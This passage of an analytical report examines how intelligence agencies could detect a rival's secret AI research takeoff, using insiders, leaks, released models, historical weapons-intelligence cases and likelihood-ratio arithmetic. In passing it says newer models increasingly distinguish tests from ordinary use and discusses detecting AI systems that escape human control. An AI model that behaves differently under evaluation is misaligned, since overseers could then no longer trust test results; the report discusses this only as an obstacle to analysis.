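| Released models | Ability; a takeoff well under way | Weeks to months | The best models stay internal, or the skills are copied |

### Insiders and intercepts

A well-placed insider is the best source on what a rival intends. Senior managers would know in advance about a plan to hand research over to AI systems, and when the next model was due. An ordinary researcher would know less about the plan but could describe how much work the AI agents did and how the newest model performed in tests. Either might fail to notice that a takeoff had begun, since even Anthropic was slow to recognise how much AI was speeding up its research.

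Reporting from human sources is often slow. An agency may need years to recruit someone in the right place, and a source who can safely make contact only once a month could be silent for a third of a 90-day warning period. A rival that discovers the source can feed them false information instead of arresting them. Honest sources can also mislead if the rival divides its work so that each team sees only a small part.

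Intercepted messages and stolen files can reach an agency within hours. They can also show that a takeoff has begun, because an agency inside a developer's network could read the company's figures on automation and the pace of progress. Scher notes that researchers often leave a paper trail because they benefit from recording their ideas and experiments, and that financial intelligence might reveal chip rentals or hiring. Scher also thinks corporate security is unlikely to keep out a well-resourced state.

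An agency might even steal a model and test it, an option that Scher and Thiergart mention. The results would be direct evidence of the rival's ability. But tests often fail to bring out everything a model can do, and newer models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use.

An agency's access to a rival's network can end overnight. The agency could not tell from the loss alone whether the rival had made a routine security upgrade or was hiding a takeoff. A rival that noticed the intrusion could also leave the access in place and plant false test results.

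These methods work best when the agency already knows which developer to watch. Scher treats the search for unknown projects as a separate task. Scher considers AI research harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres, and it needs relatively few chips. For now, tracking researchers can help. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of them can advance the frontier, few enough for an agency to notice if a group of prominent ones disappeared from public view. Tracking them will become less useful once AI systems can do the research, because a secret project will then need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model.

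Scher still rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find covert projects, but that judgment assumes an international agreement that bans the research. Employees of a covert project would then be breaking the law, and some might want to report it. Without an agreement, staff at a company that automates its research would have no violation to report.

### Whistleblowers and leaks

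Employees of American AI companies already talk to outsiders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. If a reporter can find that many, a foreign intelligence service can probably find some too.

Analysts would often find it hard to turn what such people disclose into a warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Coxon was more credible because he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still owned equity in OpenAI, a competitor. But a belief about the end of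 the decade would not help an analyst decide whether a takeoff was weeks away.

Accidental leaks can be more specific. In March 2026, the month before Anthropic announced Mythos, a data leak revealed that the company was testing the model. A leaked draft blog post, quoted by Fortune (2026), described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Any foreign agency could have learned this for free before the announcement. But Anthropic wrote the draft for publication, so it may have overstated the model's abilities, and no agency can count on a similar leak about the next model.

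A whistleblower who reported the start of a takeoff might not be believed. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, predicts that the public would dismiss a claim such as "our AI is capable of massively speeding up research" as hype, though it might take a report of real harm more seriously. A reader of the essay adds that a company could discredit whistleblowers in advance by arranging frequent fake leaks. A real whistleblower would then need proof, such as logs of a model doing research on its own or a large volume of internal correspondence. Unlike the public, an intelligence agency could check such material against its other sources, but this would take time.

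Governments can encourage more people to come forward. Scher suggests secure channels, asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Asylum would probably matter most to someone in an authoritarian country. Even with these measures, governments would not control the timing, because whistleblowers decide when to speak.

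### A project with few people in it

The secret-explosion essay argues that a company could hide a takeoff because AI systems would be doing most of the work, so a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. This is a response to the usual objection that hundreds of employees would know about the takeoff. The company could monitor everything the AI workers did, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving. Few employers could do this with a human workforce, even if they were willing to.

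The remaining people would also be easier to manage. The essay suggests that a company could move junior researchers to other projects to avoid alerting outsiders with a wave of departures. It could also use AI systems to monitor staff computers for whistleblowing attempts and to keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each insider has a 0.2% chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak within three months is then 99.8% with 1,000 insiders and 11% with 20. This calculation leaves out the researchers who were moved elsewhere, who would remember what they had been working on and might guess the rest.

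The essay's author thinks a secret intelligence explosion is "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning", and raises several objections to the argument. One is that the project's computing and energy needs would be hard to hide. The author replies that most of the construction would happen before the takeoff. The reply is persuasive for a large commercial developer, which could use the data centres it already runs, but less so for a secret project that has to build its own.

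Fundraising is a bigger obstacle. The author guesses that an intelligence explosion would most likely cost $10 billion to $100 billion, within a range from $70 million to $2 trillion. Investors usually want to see users and revenue, so a company could keep selling weaker models, or give a few firms in fields such as quantitative finance limited access to better ones. It might also ask investors to fund a system it would not show publicly, but it would have to tell them something, and each of them could become a source.

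Another objection is that powerful models may need to learn from interactions with customers, so a developer could not keep its best ones entirely to itself. The essay also considers the risk that employees will leak. That risk grows with the number who know, so it depends on how much of the work still needs people.

The last objection is that foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably discover the project anyway, so a government would have less reason to make it secret. The author finds each objection reasonable but none decisive. The last one is circular as evidence that agencies would detect a project, because it assumes they would. But an AI workforce would change what agencies should look for. The complete records that let managers monitor their AI workers would be extremely valuable to a hacker who got into the network. Having fewer insiders would weaken human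 intelligence, while signals intelligence might become more productive if an agency could get past the tighter security that such a company might adopt.

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were willing to talk to reporters in late 2026, which shows that neither company was close to this level of secrecy. Human sources are therefore likely to be most useful before a takeoff and in its early stages, while many people still work on the research. If an agency waited until the takeoff began to recruit them, there might be few people left who knew about the research.

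### Published papers and released models

Developers decide which research to publish and have commercial reasons to keep their best ideas secret. Scher expects that if frontier groups stopped publishing or leaking their methods, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knew, perhaps several months behind the frontier. Papers are therefore useful for judging a rival's general ability over a year or more, but they are poor evidence of a particular decision or the start of a takeoff.

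In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. After interviewing 14 specialists, they concluded that open sources can reveal anomalies and track capability trends, but cannot by themselves detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most informative records, such as internal logs, are proprietary. The specialists had most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models. That method would help little in detecting a takeoff, because a developer's own research agents can run inside its data centres without sending requests over the public internet.

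Public models may also be much weaker than internal ones. Mills' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. They said employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anonymous sources cannot establish the size of the gap, but some results are public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

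An internal model may also be specialised for research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and which it did not plan to release. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, so scores on this test do not always rise with each new model. Still, a foreign agency that knew only the index score would probably have underestimated what Model 2 could contribute to research.

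The same delay between finishing a model and releasing it hides more progress as development speeds up. If a developer releases every model four months after finishing it, outsiders see technology that is four months behind at today's pace. At ten times that pace, the same delay hides what would be 40 months of progress at today's rate. The secret-explosion essay points out that if companies kept to their usual release schedule during a takeoff, progress could seem fairly smooth to insiders and very jumpy to everyone else. The first evidence an agency saw might then be a big jump in a public model, several months after the takeoff began.

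### What American agencies can see of Chinese laboratories

The most detailed public example of American intelligence on Chinese AI developers is a September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that language models process) from American systems since at least late 2024.

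For several of the companies, the advisory names the American models they used, the rough period and the skills they wanted to copy. For example, it says Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) describes this detail as a step beyond earlier accusations. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said that companies worldwide, including American ones, use distillation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

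The agencies could have got much of this from American companies' records, without access to a Chinese laboratory. In February Anthropic had already linked DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. The agencies say only that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the campaigns, either because they had no conclusive evidence or because they did not want to reveal it.

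The Chinese company MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for its own software development. When a Chinese company relies on an American agent for this work, the American provider can directly observe part of how the company automates its AI research. But a company close to a takeoff would probably have models of its own that were good enough for this work, and the American provider could then no longer observe it.

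A sudden fall in distillation might suggest that a Chinese developer no longer needed to copy American models. It could also mean that the developer had found a better way to hide the copying, or that American companies had blocked it. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing their best models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and American agencies would see less of what those companies were trying to learn.

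The advisory's dates are also unreliable. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and released R1 in early 2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, and their classified reports may be more careful. Even so, an error of a few months would make a short-range takeoff warning useless.

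Heavy distillation suggests that a developer is behind now, but it may also give the developer a model good enough to start automating its own research. Broadband Breakfast reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded from the evidence of distillation that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us". That does not follow, and an agency that shared his confidence might dismiss real signs of a Chinese takeoff.

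### Which side has the better view

Beijing can learn a lot about American projects from public sources. Anthropic publishes risk reports, OpenAI has released figures on its agents' work, and employees of both companies talk to the press. The information is fairly recent. Anthropic's August report covered events up to July 15, according to thezvi. If Scher is right about corporate security, Chinese intelligence could also obtain some of what the companies withhold. These advantages partly make up for how little satellites would show of a software takeoff in the United States.

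Chinese agencies would still have to sort useful evidence from hype and from disagreements among American experts. They could also be deceived if they tested American models through disguised accounts. The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to users they suspect of distillation, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies can move such users to weaker models without telling them. A Chinese analyst whose account looked suspicious might therefore underestimate even the public American models.

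Many Chinese models have public weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so American analysts can run them on their own computers for as long as they like, and the developer cannot change the answers. But the results may overstate the developer's ability to do original research. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The most worrying result would be a Chinese model that was better at AI research than any American system, public or internal, because copying alone would be unlikely to explain it.

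Public weights reveal little about what a Chinese laboratory is doing or plans to do. American agencies need insiders or intercepts to learn that, and Chinese laboratories are probably harder to penetrate than American ones. An employee who helped a foreign service would risk severe punishment in a country with extensive state surveillance. The US government does not disclose what sources it has inside these companies, so outsiders cannot judge how well it has penetrated them.

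Both countries could become more secretive as a takeoff approached. An American company that kept its best models internal might also publish less about them, and a Chinese developer might stop releasing weights. Analysts should treat either change as only a weak sign of a takeoff, because companies also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy.

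## How well agencies detected secret technology programmes in the past

Intelligence agencies have tried to track rivals' secret technology programmes since the Second World War, and historians can now read many of their old estimates. Six cases give a rough idea of how often the agencies were right. Five involve weapons: the German atomic bomb project, the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the Soviet biological weapons programme, India's nuclear tests of 1998 and Iraq's supposed weapons in 2003. The sixth is R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

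In these cases, the agencies had to learn whether a programme existed, judge how far it had come and predict when it would produce a breakthrough. These were separate tasks, though accounts often describe a single success or failure.

### Whether a programme existed

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its work on them, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. An anthrax leak in April 1979 gave Western agencies good reason to be suspicious. Spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that explanation plausible.

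Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. By then the programme employed tens of thousands of people and had been running in its expanded form for about 15 years. Biopreparat's deputy head defected in 1992 and supplied much more detail.

Satellites could photograph the Soviet bioweapons buildings but could not show what they were for, because the equipment that grows anthrax also makes vaccines. Automated AI research is hard to identify for the same reason, since it runs on the same chips that serve customers. The Soviet case also shows that an agency may wait a long time for the right defector, even when thousands of people know the secret.

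American agencies made the opposite mistake about Iraq. A 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of American assessment, judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. According to *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), analysts based this judgement on Saddam Hussein's earlier use of such weapons, his past deceptions and his repeated obstruction of UN inspectors. American forces found no such programmes after the 2003 invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, which led the search, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, about 11 years before the estimate.

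Iraq's own behaviour probably contributed to the error. According to *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of how three countries' agencies judged nuclear programmes, Iraq was deliberately vague to deter Iran, and this most likely influenced the American assessments. An AI developer might also want rivals or investors to overestimate its unreleased models. An agency that already believed that a secret takeoff was under way could then treat both the developer's boasts and any lack of evidence as confirmation.

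### How far it had come

Fear of a German atomic bomb helped persuade the United States to build its own. Germany had a uranium research project, but its officials decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to make a bomb, and its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans kept treating the contest as a close race for more than two years after that decision. In November 1944 Alsos, a scientific intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

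Historians usually count the American effort to track Germany's atomic bomb programme during the Second World War as a success. The review of Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* in War on the Rocks notes that American intelligence ultimately concluded, correctly, that the Germans were well behind. Jackson explains in *Book Review Roundtable* that Houghton credits central control of the effort under General Leslie Groves, who also ran the American bomb project. Central control probably helped, but Groves also had an army that could occupy the laboratories and seize the files, which no agency watching a rival's AI project in peacetime will have.

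The Americans made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, underestimating its atomic bomb project. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the mistake to the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, whose analysts thought a uranium shortage would hold the project back. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1% or 2% uranium. The Americans and British also bought up supplies elsewhere and restricted equipment exports, and the analysts assumed these controls were working.

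Strong evidence against that assumption arrived in January 1947, when a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of this purity can separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

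In a June report, CIA analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor because their estimated uranium reserves could not supply two large ones. In fact, the Soviets had been mining usable deposits in the Urals since 1946. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed the calcium going to a known uranium plant near Moscow, and the CIA confirmed from samples that it was suitable for making uranium. Even so, by December the analysts expected a Soviet bomb later than they had before.

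The CIA was also watching the wrong material. Making plutonium requires large amounts of either heavy water or pure graphite. The agency knew that the Soviets could produce heavy water on a large scale, but not that they had chosen graphite for their plutonium reactor, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

American officials made a similar mistake about Chinese AI, this time over chips rather than uranium. Langan Riekhof and Lin say that DeepSeek overturned the assumption that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's R1 model partly to advances in algorithms. An agency that mainly counted chips and data centres would miss such advances. Soviet engineers had learned to work with poor ore, and Mike Kuiken, a commissioner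 quoted by The Washington Times (2025), argued that export controls push Chinese engineers to find other routes.

Information about DeepSeek was public before investors reacted to its models. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, Chinese media had profiled the company and its pursuit of human-level AI since 2023, and some private analysts in the West had written about its abilities. The Hoover Institution found five openly available research papers by the company. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Investors had a great deal of money at stake, but they took a month to react to V3. The chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on January 27, according to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*.

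Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said that DeepSeek had surprised them. It is hard to say how wrong they had been, because nobody has published an official estimate from before the release. The Washington Times reported that OpenAI had told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, the model to which reviewers compared it. OpenAI's estimate was therefore close, judging by release dates, and officials seem to have been surprised less by the timing than by a Chinese company building such a model cheaply.

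The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies had given no warning, which is plausible but unproven. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, and the classified record might contain a warning that leaders did not read.

### When the breakthrough would come

The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate between 1946 and 1948. In October 1946, its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they doubted that the Soviets could produce one before 1953. In a July 1948 memorandum to President Truman, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

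Even the pessimistic estimates of when the Soviet Union would first test an atomic bomb were too late. The worst-case estimate in the June 1947 report was January 1950, four months after the test took place in August 1949. British intelligence forecast January 1951.

The size of the CIA's error depends on which of its estimates one uses. Its director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, which is roughly true of its earliest date, mid-1950. The committee's chairman then read out the "most probable" date, which was wrong by nearly four years. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more, which is too high for either date. A future agency that gave both an earliest and a most likely date for a takeoff could also defend its forecast by citing whichever date proved closer.

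Steury blames much of the error on the analysts' use of the American project as a timetable. The Soviets had German scientists, published American information and material from spies, and they knew that a bomb would work. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, says espionage saved them a year or two. An analyst today would make the same mistake by assuming that a Chinese developer would need as long as Anthropic or OpenAI to automate its research. The Chinese developer could copy methods or steal a model.

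The US did much better at detecting the first Soviet nuclear test after it happened. Since the spring of 1949, the US Air Force had routinely flown aircraft with paper filters to catch radioactive debris. One of them picked up traces on September 3, five days after the explosion. It was the system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the previous 111. The Air Force sent more flights, several laboratories analysed the debris separately, and the Navy found further evidence in rainwater. History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* reports that Hillenkoetter told Truman about the unusual radioactivity on September 9, when its cause was still uncertain. Truman announced the test on September 23.

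Three days before that announcement, the CIA's estimates office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953, four years later, as the most probable date. Another part of the government was already confirming that the event had occurred.

The CIA's failure to anticipate India's nuclear tests in May 1998 was mainly one of timing. The agency had studied India's nuclear programme since 1958 and knew India could build a nuclear device, because it had exploded one in 1974. The Hindu nationalist party that won the 1998 election had promised in its manifesto to "induct" nuclear weapons. But a CIA paper of April 13 suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent, according to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006). India tested on May 11, about seven weeks after the new government took office.

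American agencies had done better in late 1995, when they spotted preparations at the same site. The satellite pictures were "as clear as mud", according to a document that Burr (2013) published, but Washington protested and India did not test. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998) reports that many observers credit the protest with stopping the test, and adds that the protest may have taught India what American satellites could see. In 1998 India took great care to avoid preparations that satellites would easily detect, and apparently told only a few senior officials and ministers. Indian leaders also assured American diplomats that they would do nothing hasty.

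The agencies' own habits made India's task easier. They watched the test site regularly but not constantly. A review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah found that they collected far more imagery than their staff could examine. It also criticised many analysts for assuming that the new government would break its promise, since testing would damage India's relations with the United States.

The failure in 1998 had a precedent in 1974, when India prepared an underground nuclear test without American agencies noticing. The State Department's intelligence bureau had predicted in early 1972 that India could do this, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. British intelligence had told ministers in 1969 that it could give six months' warning of an atmospheric test and longer for a full-scale underground one. *Separating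 isotope facts from fallacies* points out that it gave no such warning in 1974, although the British had allowed that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice.

Agencies can sometimes predict the timing of an event a few weeks ahead. After India's nuclear tests in May 1998, American intelligence said that Pakistan would probably follow, and Pakistan tested later that month. Pakistan had an obvious reason to act soon, and analysts were already watching it closely. If one AI developer's takeoff became public, agencies could similarly expect its rivals to speed up, but they would have no comparable event to help them predict the first takeoff.

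### Scoring the six cases

The table scores what agencies believed before the event or, for programmes without a single breakthrough, before the truth came out.

| Case | Existence | Progress | Timing | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Known | Overestimated until late 1944 | No bomb to date | More than two years |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Known | Underestimated | Missed, then detected in five days | Ten months to nearly four years |
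| Soviet biological weapons | Suspected | Underestimated until 1989 | No single event | About 15 years |
| Indian nuclear tests, 1998 | Known | Judged correctly | Missed | No warning |
| Iraqi weapons, 2003 | Wrongly believed | Overestimated | No event to date | About 11 years for the nuclear programme |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Public | Underestimated | Apparently missed | Probably months |

Agencies clearly knew of the programme in four of the six cases. They judged its progress correctly in one, and they predicted none of the three breakthroughs. The sample is far too small to give a reliable success rate. Even an agency that could predict half of all breakthroughs would miss three in a row one time in eight.

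The cases are also a biased sample, because most are famous for having surprised someone. Legislatures and journalists investigate failures, while few people write books about correct estimates. Agencies may also keep a success secret to protect their sources or methods. The 1995 warning about India became public, but the detailed documents that Burr edited did not appear until 2013. Agencies could already have had similar successes against AI developers without outsiders knowing.

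Larger studies correct for some of this bias and find that agencies did better. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) scored 199 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries intended to seek nuclear weapons, and found close to 80% of them correct. Alex Bollfrass compared American, British and German estimates from the Cold War and wrote in Good Authority that the American and British ones were right well over 90% of the time, while the West and East German ones were wrong about half the time.

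Most of those assessments addressed easier questions than when a takeoff would happen. Those Miller scored usually looked ten years ahead. Miller's online appendix shows that assessments with a narrower time frame were correct about 34 percentage points less often, after allowing for differences between countries and periods. The appendix also leaves out 54 assessments that were too vague to score, with words such as "might" or "possibly". A warning that a rival "might" start a takeoff soon would also be too vague to score.

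The analysts in Miller's study improved quickly, from being right 39% of the time in 1957 to 92% in 1960. Events they treated as certain happened 43% of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 94% of the time from 1960 to 1966. Miller concludes that they learned from their early mistakes, and argues that new satellites cannot explain the change because the satellites were mostly pointed at other countries. The analysts could learn because they repeatedly assessed the nuclear programmes of dozens of countries, whereas analysts watching for an AI takeoff will have had no earlier takeoff to learn from.

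Scholars disagree about whether agencies tend to overestimate or underestimate secret programmes. Bollfrass found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, which makes the overestimate of Iraq an exception. Alexander Montgomery-Amo, whose work Koch describes in *Weapons grade*, found that the United States had overestimated nine of 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons, often because existing policy influenced the analysis. The two counts are not directly comparable, since Bollfrass scored individual estimates and Montgomery-Amo scored countries. Neither gives agencies good reason to adjust every AI estimate in the same direction.

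### How far the comparison with AI holds

The air filters of 1949 worked because every atmospheric nuclear explosion releases distinctive debris that the wind carries across borders. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, doubts that the first superintelligence will leave any equivalent evidence, and thinks neither side is likely to know when a self-improvement loop has properly begun. They may recognise it gradually, after months of argument. Even the nuclear evidence did not convince some senior American officials until they saw corroborating material.

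The Air Force also knew what to look for. Researchers had developed their methods using debris from American tests before the first Soviet test. American agencies could make a similar start by studying automated research at companies in the United States to learn which internal figures change first. METR's investigation of Anthropic is a small example. Wind carried the Soviet debris across the border, but agencies would still need a way to observe these internal figures inside China.

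Some evidence may become useful only later. The Air Force's acoustic records were no help in September 1949. Once analysts knew roughly when the first Soviet nuclear test had happened, they went back to the records and found weak signals at two stations that helped to fix its time and place. An agency that stored years of power readings, network traffic and test results from released models might date a takeoff in the same way. This would come too late to serve as a warning, but it would help the agency understand what had happened and perhaps recognise the next takeoff.

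A late answer also did less harm in 1949 than it might in a takeoff. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, so the United States could miss the date of the test by years and still have time to respond. Hillenkoetter's most generous estimate of the CIA's error was about ten months. In the growth model's central case, going from a doubled pace to a tenfold pace takes less time than that.

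AI developers are much more open than Soviet bomb designers were. They buy chips from a few suppliers, sell products, publish papers and boast about their progress. The Soviet project had no customers, and by March 1948 CIA officers abroad were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union. An agency today is therefore very unlikely to overlook a leading AI company altogether. A covert government project that used stolen models and undeclared chips would be closer to the Soviet case.

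Commercial openness helps less with judging progress and timing. Bollfrass found that intelligence on nuclear programmes that relied heavily on imports was typically less accurate. Western agencies watched the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan begin his career as an importer but still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Agencies also made more errors about larger and more complex programmes and about those that included nuclear energy, and collecting more information did not seem to make up for the difficulty. A big AI company that serves millions of customers and runs its research on the same chips is similar in all these respects.

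Public statements have a mixed record too. Bollfrass found formal diplomatic commitments informative, especially the restrictions that a government refused to accept, because the refusal suggested which options it wanted to keep. Inspections of civilian nuclear sites also tended to improve intelligence, since they made secret work nearby harder to hide. AI has no such inspection system. Campaign promises and company announcements are easier to make than treaty commitments, but analysts can be wrong to dismiss them, as they were with India's 1998 manifesto. Analysts cannot believe them all either, because several AI companies announce every few months that they intend to automate research.

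Rivalry could instead lead agencies to overestimate a rival's progress. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* found that agencies did not habitually exaggerate nuclear dangers, except where they expected an arms race. Washington and Beijing both already describe AI as a race. Analysts who assume each side must respond to the other's advances may therefore see a takeoff where a company is only building data centres for its customers.

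Of the six cases, India's 1998 nuclear tests most resemble a software takeoff at a developer that already has enough chips. India's ability to test was in place and well known, and the remaining step was a decision by a few people, who needed only weeks to carry it out. They had also learned from an earlier American protest what American agencies could see. Those agencies had followed the programme for 40 years and had recently detected preparations at the same site, but they gave no warning of the tests. India's leaders did have to choose a day, which gave the agencies an advantage they would lack in a takeoff.

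## Combining the evidence and deciding when to raise the alarm

In 1998, American analysts had satellite pictures of India's test site and a manifesto that promised nuclear weapons, and they still expected no change in policy. Analysts watching a rival's AI project would have similarly suggestive evidence. They would have to estimate the probability of a takeoff from it, then decide whether that was high enough to raise the alarm. Nobody has measured how often a warning system for takeoffs would be right, so all the inputs in the following examples are illustrative.

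### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the chance that a takeoff begins in a rival's project this month is 3%, roughly what a forecaster would give if they put even odds on a takeoff within two years. Suppose also that an agency's warning system raises an alarm in 80% of the months when a takeoff begins and in 10% of the months when none does. In 1,000 such months, a takeoff begins in 30, and the system detects 24 of them. It also raises false alarms in 97 of the 970 months without a takeoff. Since 24 of the 121 alarms are real, an alarm raises the probability of a takeoff from 3% to about 20%.

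The 80% is the chance of an alarm if a takeoff begins, not the chance of a takeoff after an alarm. Because quiet months are so common, even a modest rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than real ones. If a system caught every takeoff but raised false alarms in 10% of quiet months, an alarm would raise the probability of a takeoff to only 24%. If the system raised false alarms in only 1% of quiet months, an alarm would raise the probability to 71%, even if the system missed a fifth of takeoffs.

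False alarms also accumulate. If the chance of a false alarm is 10% a month, the chance of at least one in a year without a takeoff is 72% (1 − 0.9^12). At 1% a month, it is 11%.

The value of an alarm depends just as much on how likely a takeoff was before the alarm, as the table shows for a system that detects 80% of takeoffs.

| Chance of onset before the alarm | After an alarm, if 10% of quiet months bring a false one | After an alarm, if 1% do |
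|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 45% |
| 3% | 20% | 71% |
| 6% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 67% | 95% |

The last row could describe the month after a rival finishes a promising new model, when the same alarm is far more likely to be correct than in an ordinary month.

An agency would struggle to prove that its system was as good as the right-hand column assumes. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of quiet months bring a false alarm, it would need to go about 300 quiet months, or 25 years, without one. Watching ten companies at once would shorten this to two and a half years, but only if false alarms at different companies were unrelated. The agency could not measure what share of takeoffs its system catches until some had happened.

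### Counting the same evidence twice

Analysts can combine several pieces of evidence using likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable each piece is if a takeoff is under way than if it is not. An alarm from the first warning system has a likelihood ratio of 8, because it occurs in 80% of months with an onset and 10% of months without one. To update an estimate, analysts convert the probability to odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio and convert back. For example, a 3% chance is odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 8 gives about 0.25, which is a probability of about 20%.

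Suppose an agency has three clues: an intercepted message about a major new research programme, a flatter daily pattern of power use at the rival's data centres, and tighter usage limits for the rival's customers. The agency assigns them likelihood ratios of 8, 5 and 3. If the clues are independent, analysts can multiply the ratios to get 120, which raises the probability of a takeoff from 3% to about 79%.

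But one ordinary cause could produce all three clues. A company that starts a large commercial training run will discuss it in messages, run its chips through the night and have less computing power left for customers. Once analysts have read the message, they should half expect the other two clues whether or not a takeoff is coming. If the three clues together multiply the odds of a takeoff by only 10, the probability rises to about 24%. The clues are the same in both calculations, but a government might reasonably respond very differently to the two results.

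To avoid this error, analysts can ask how surprising each new clue would be if there were no takeoff, given everything they already know. In the example, the message might keep its ratio of 8, the power data might have a ratio of 1.25 once the message is known, and the usage limits might add nothing.

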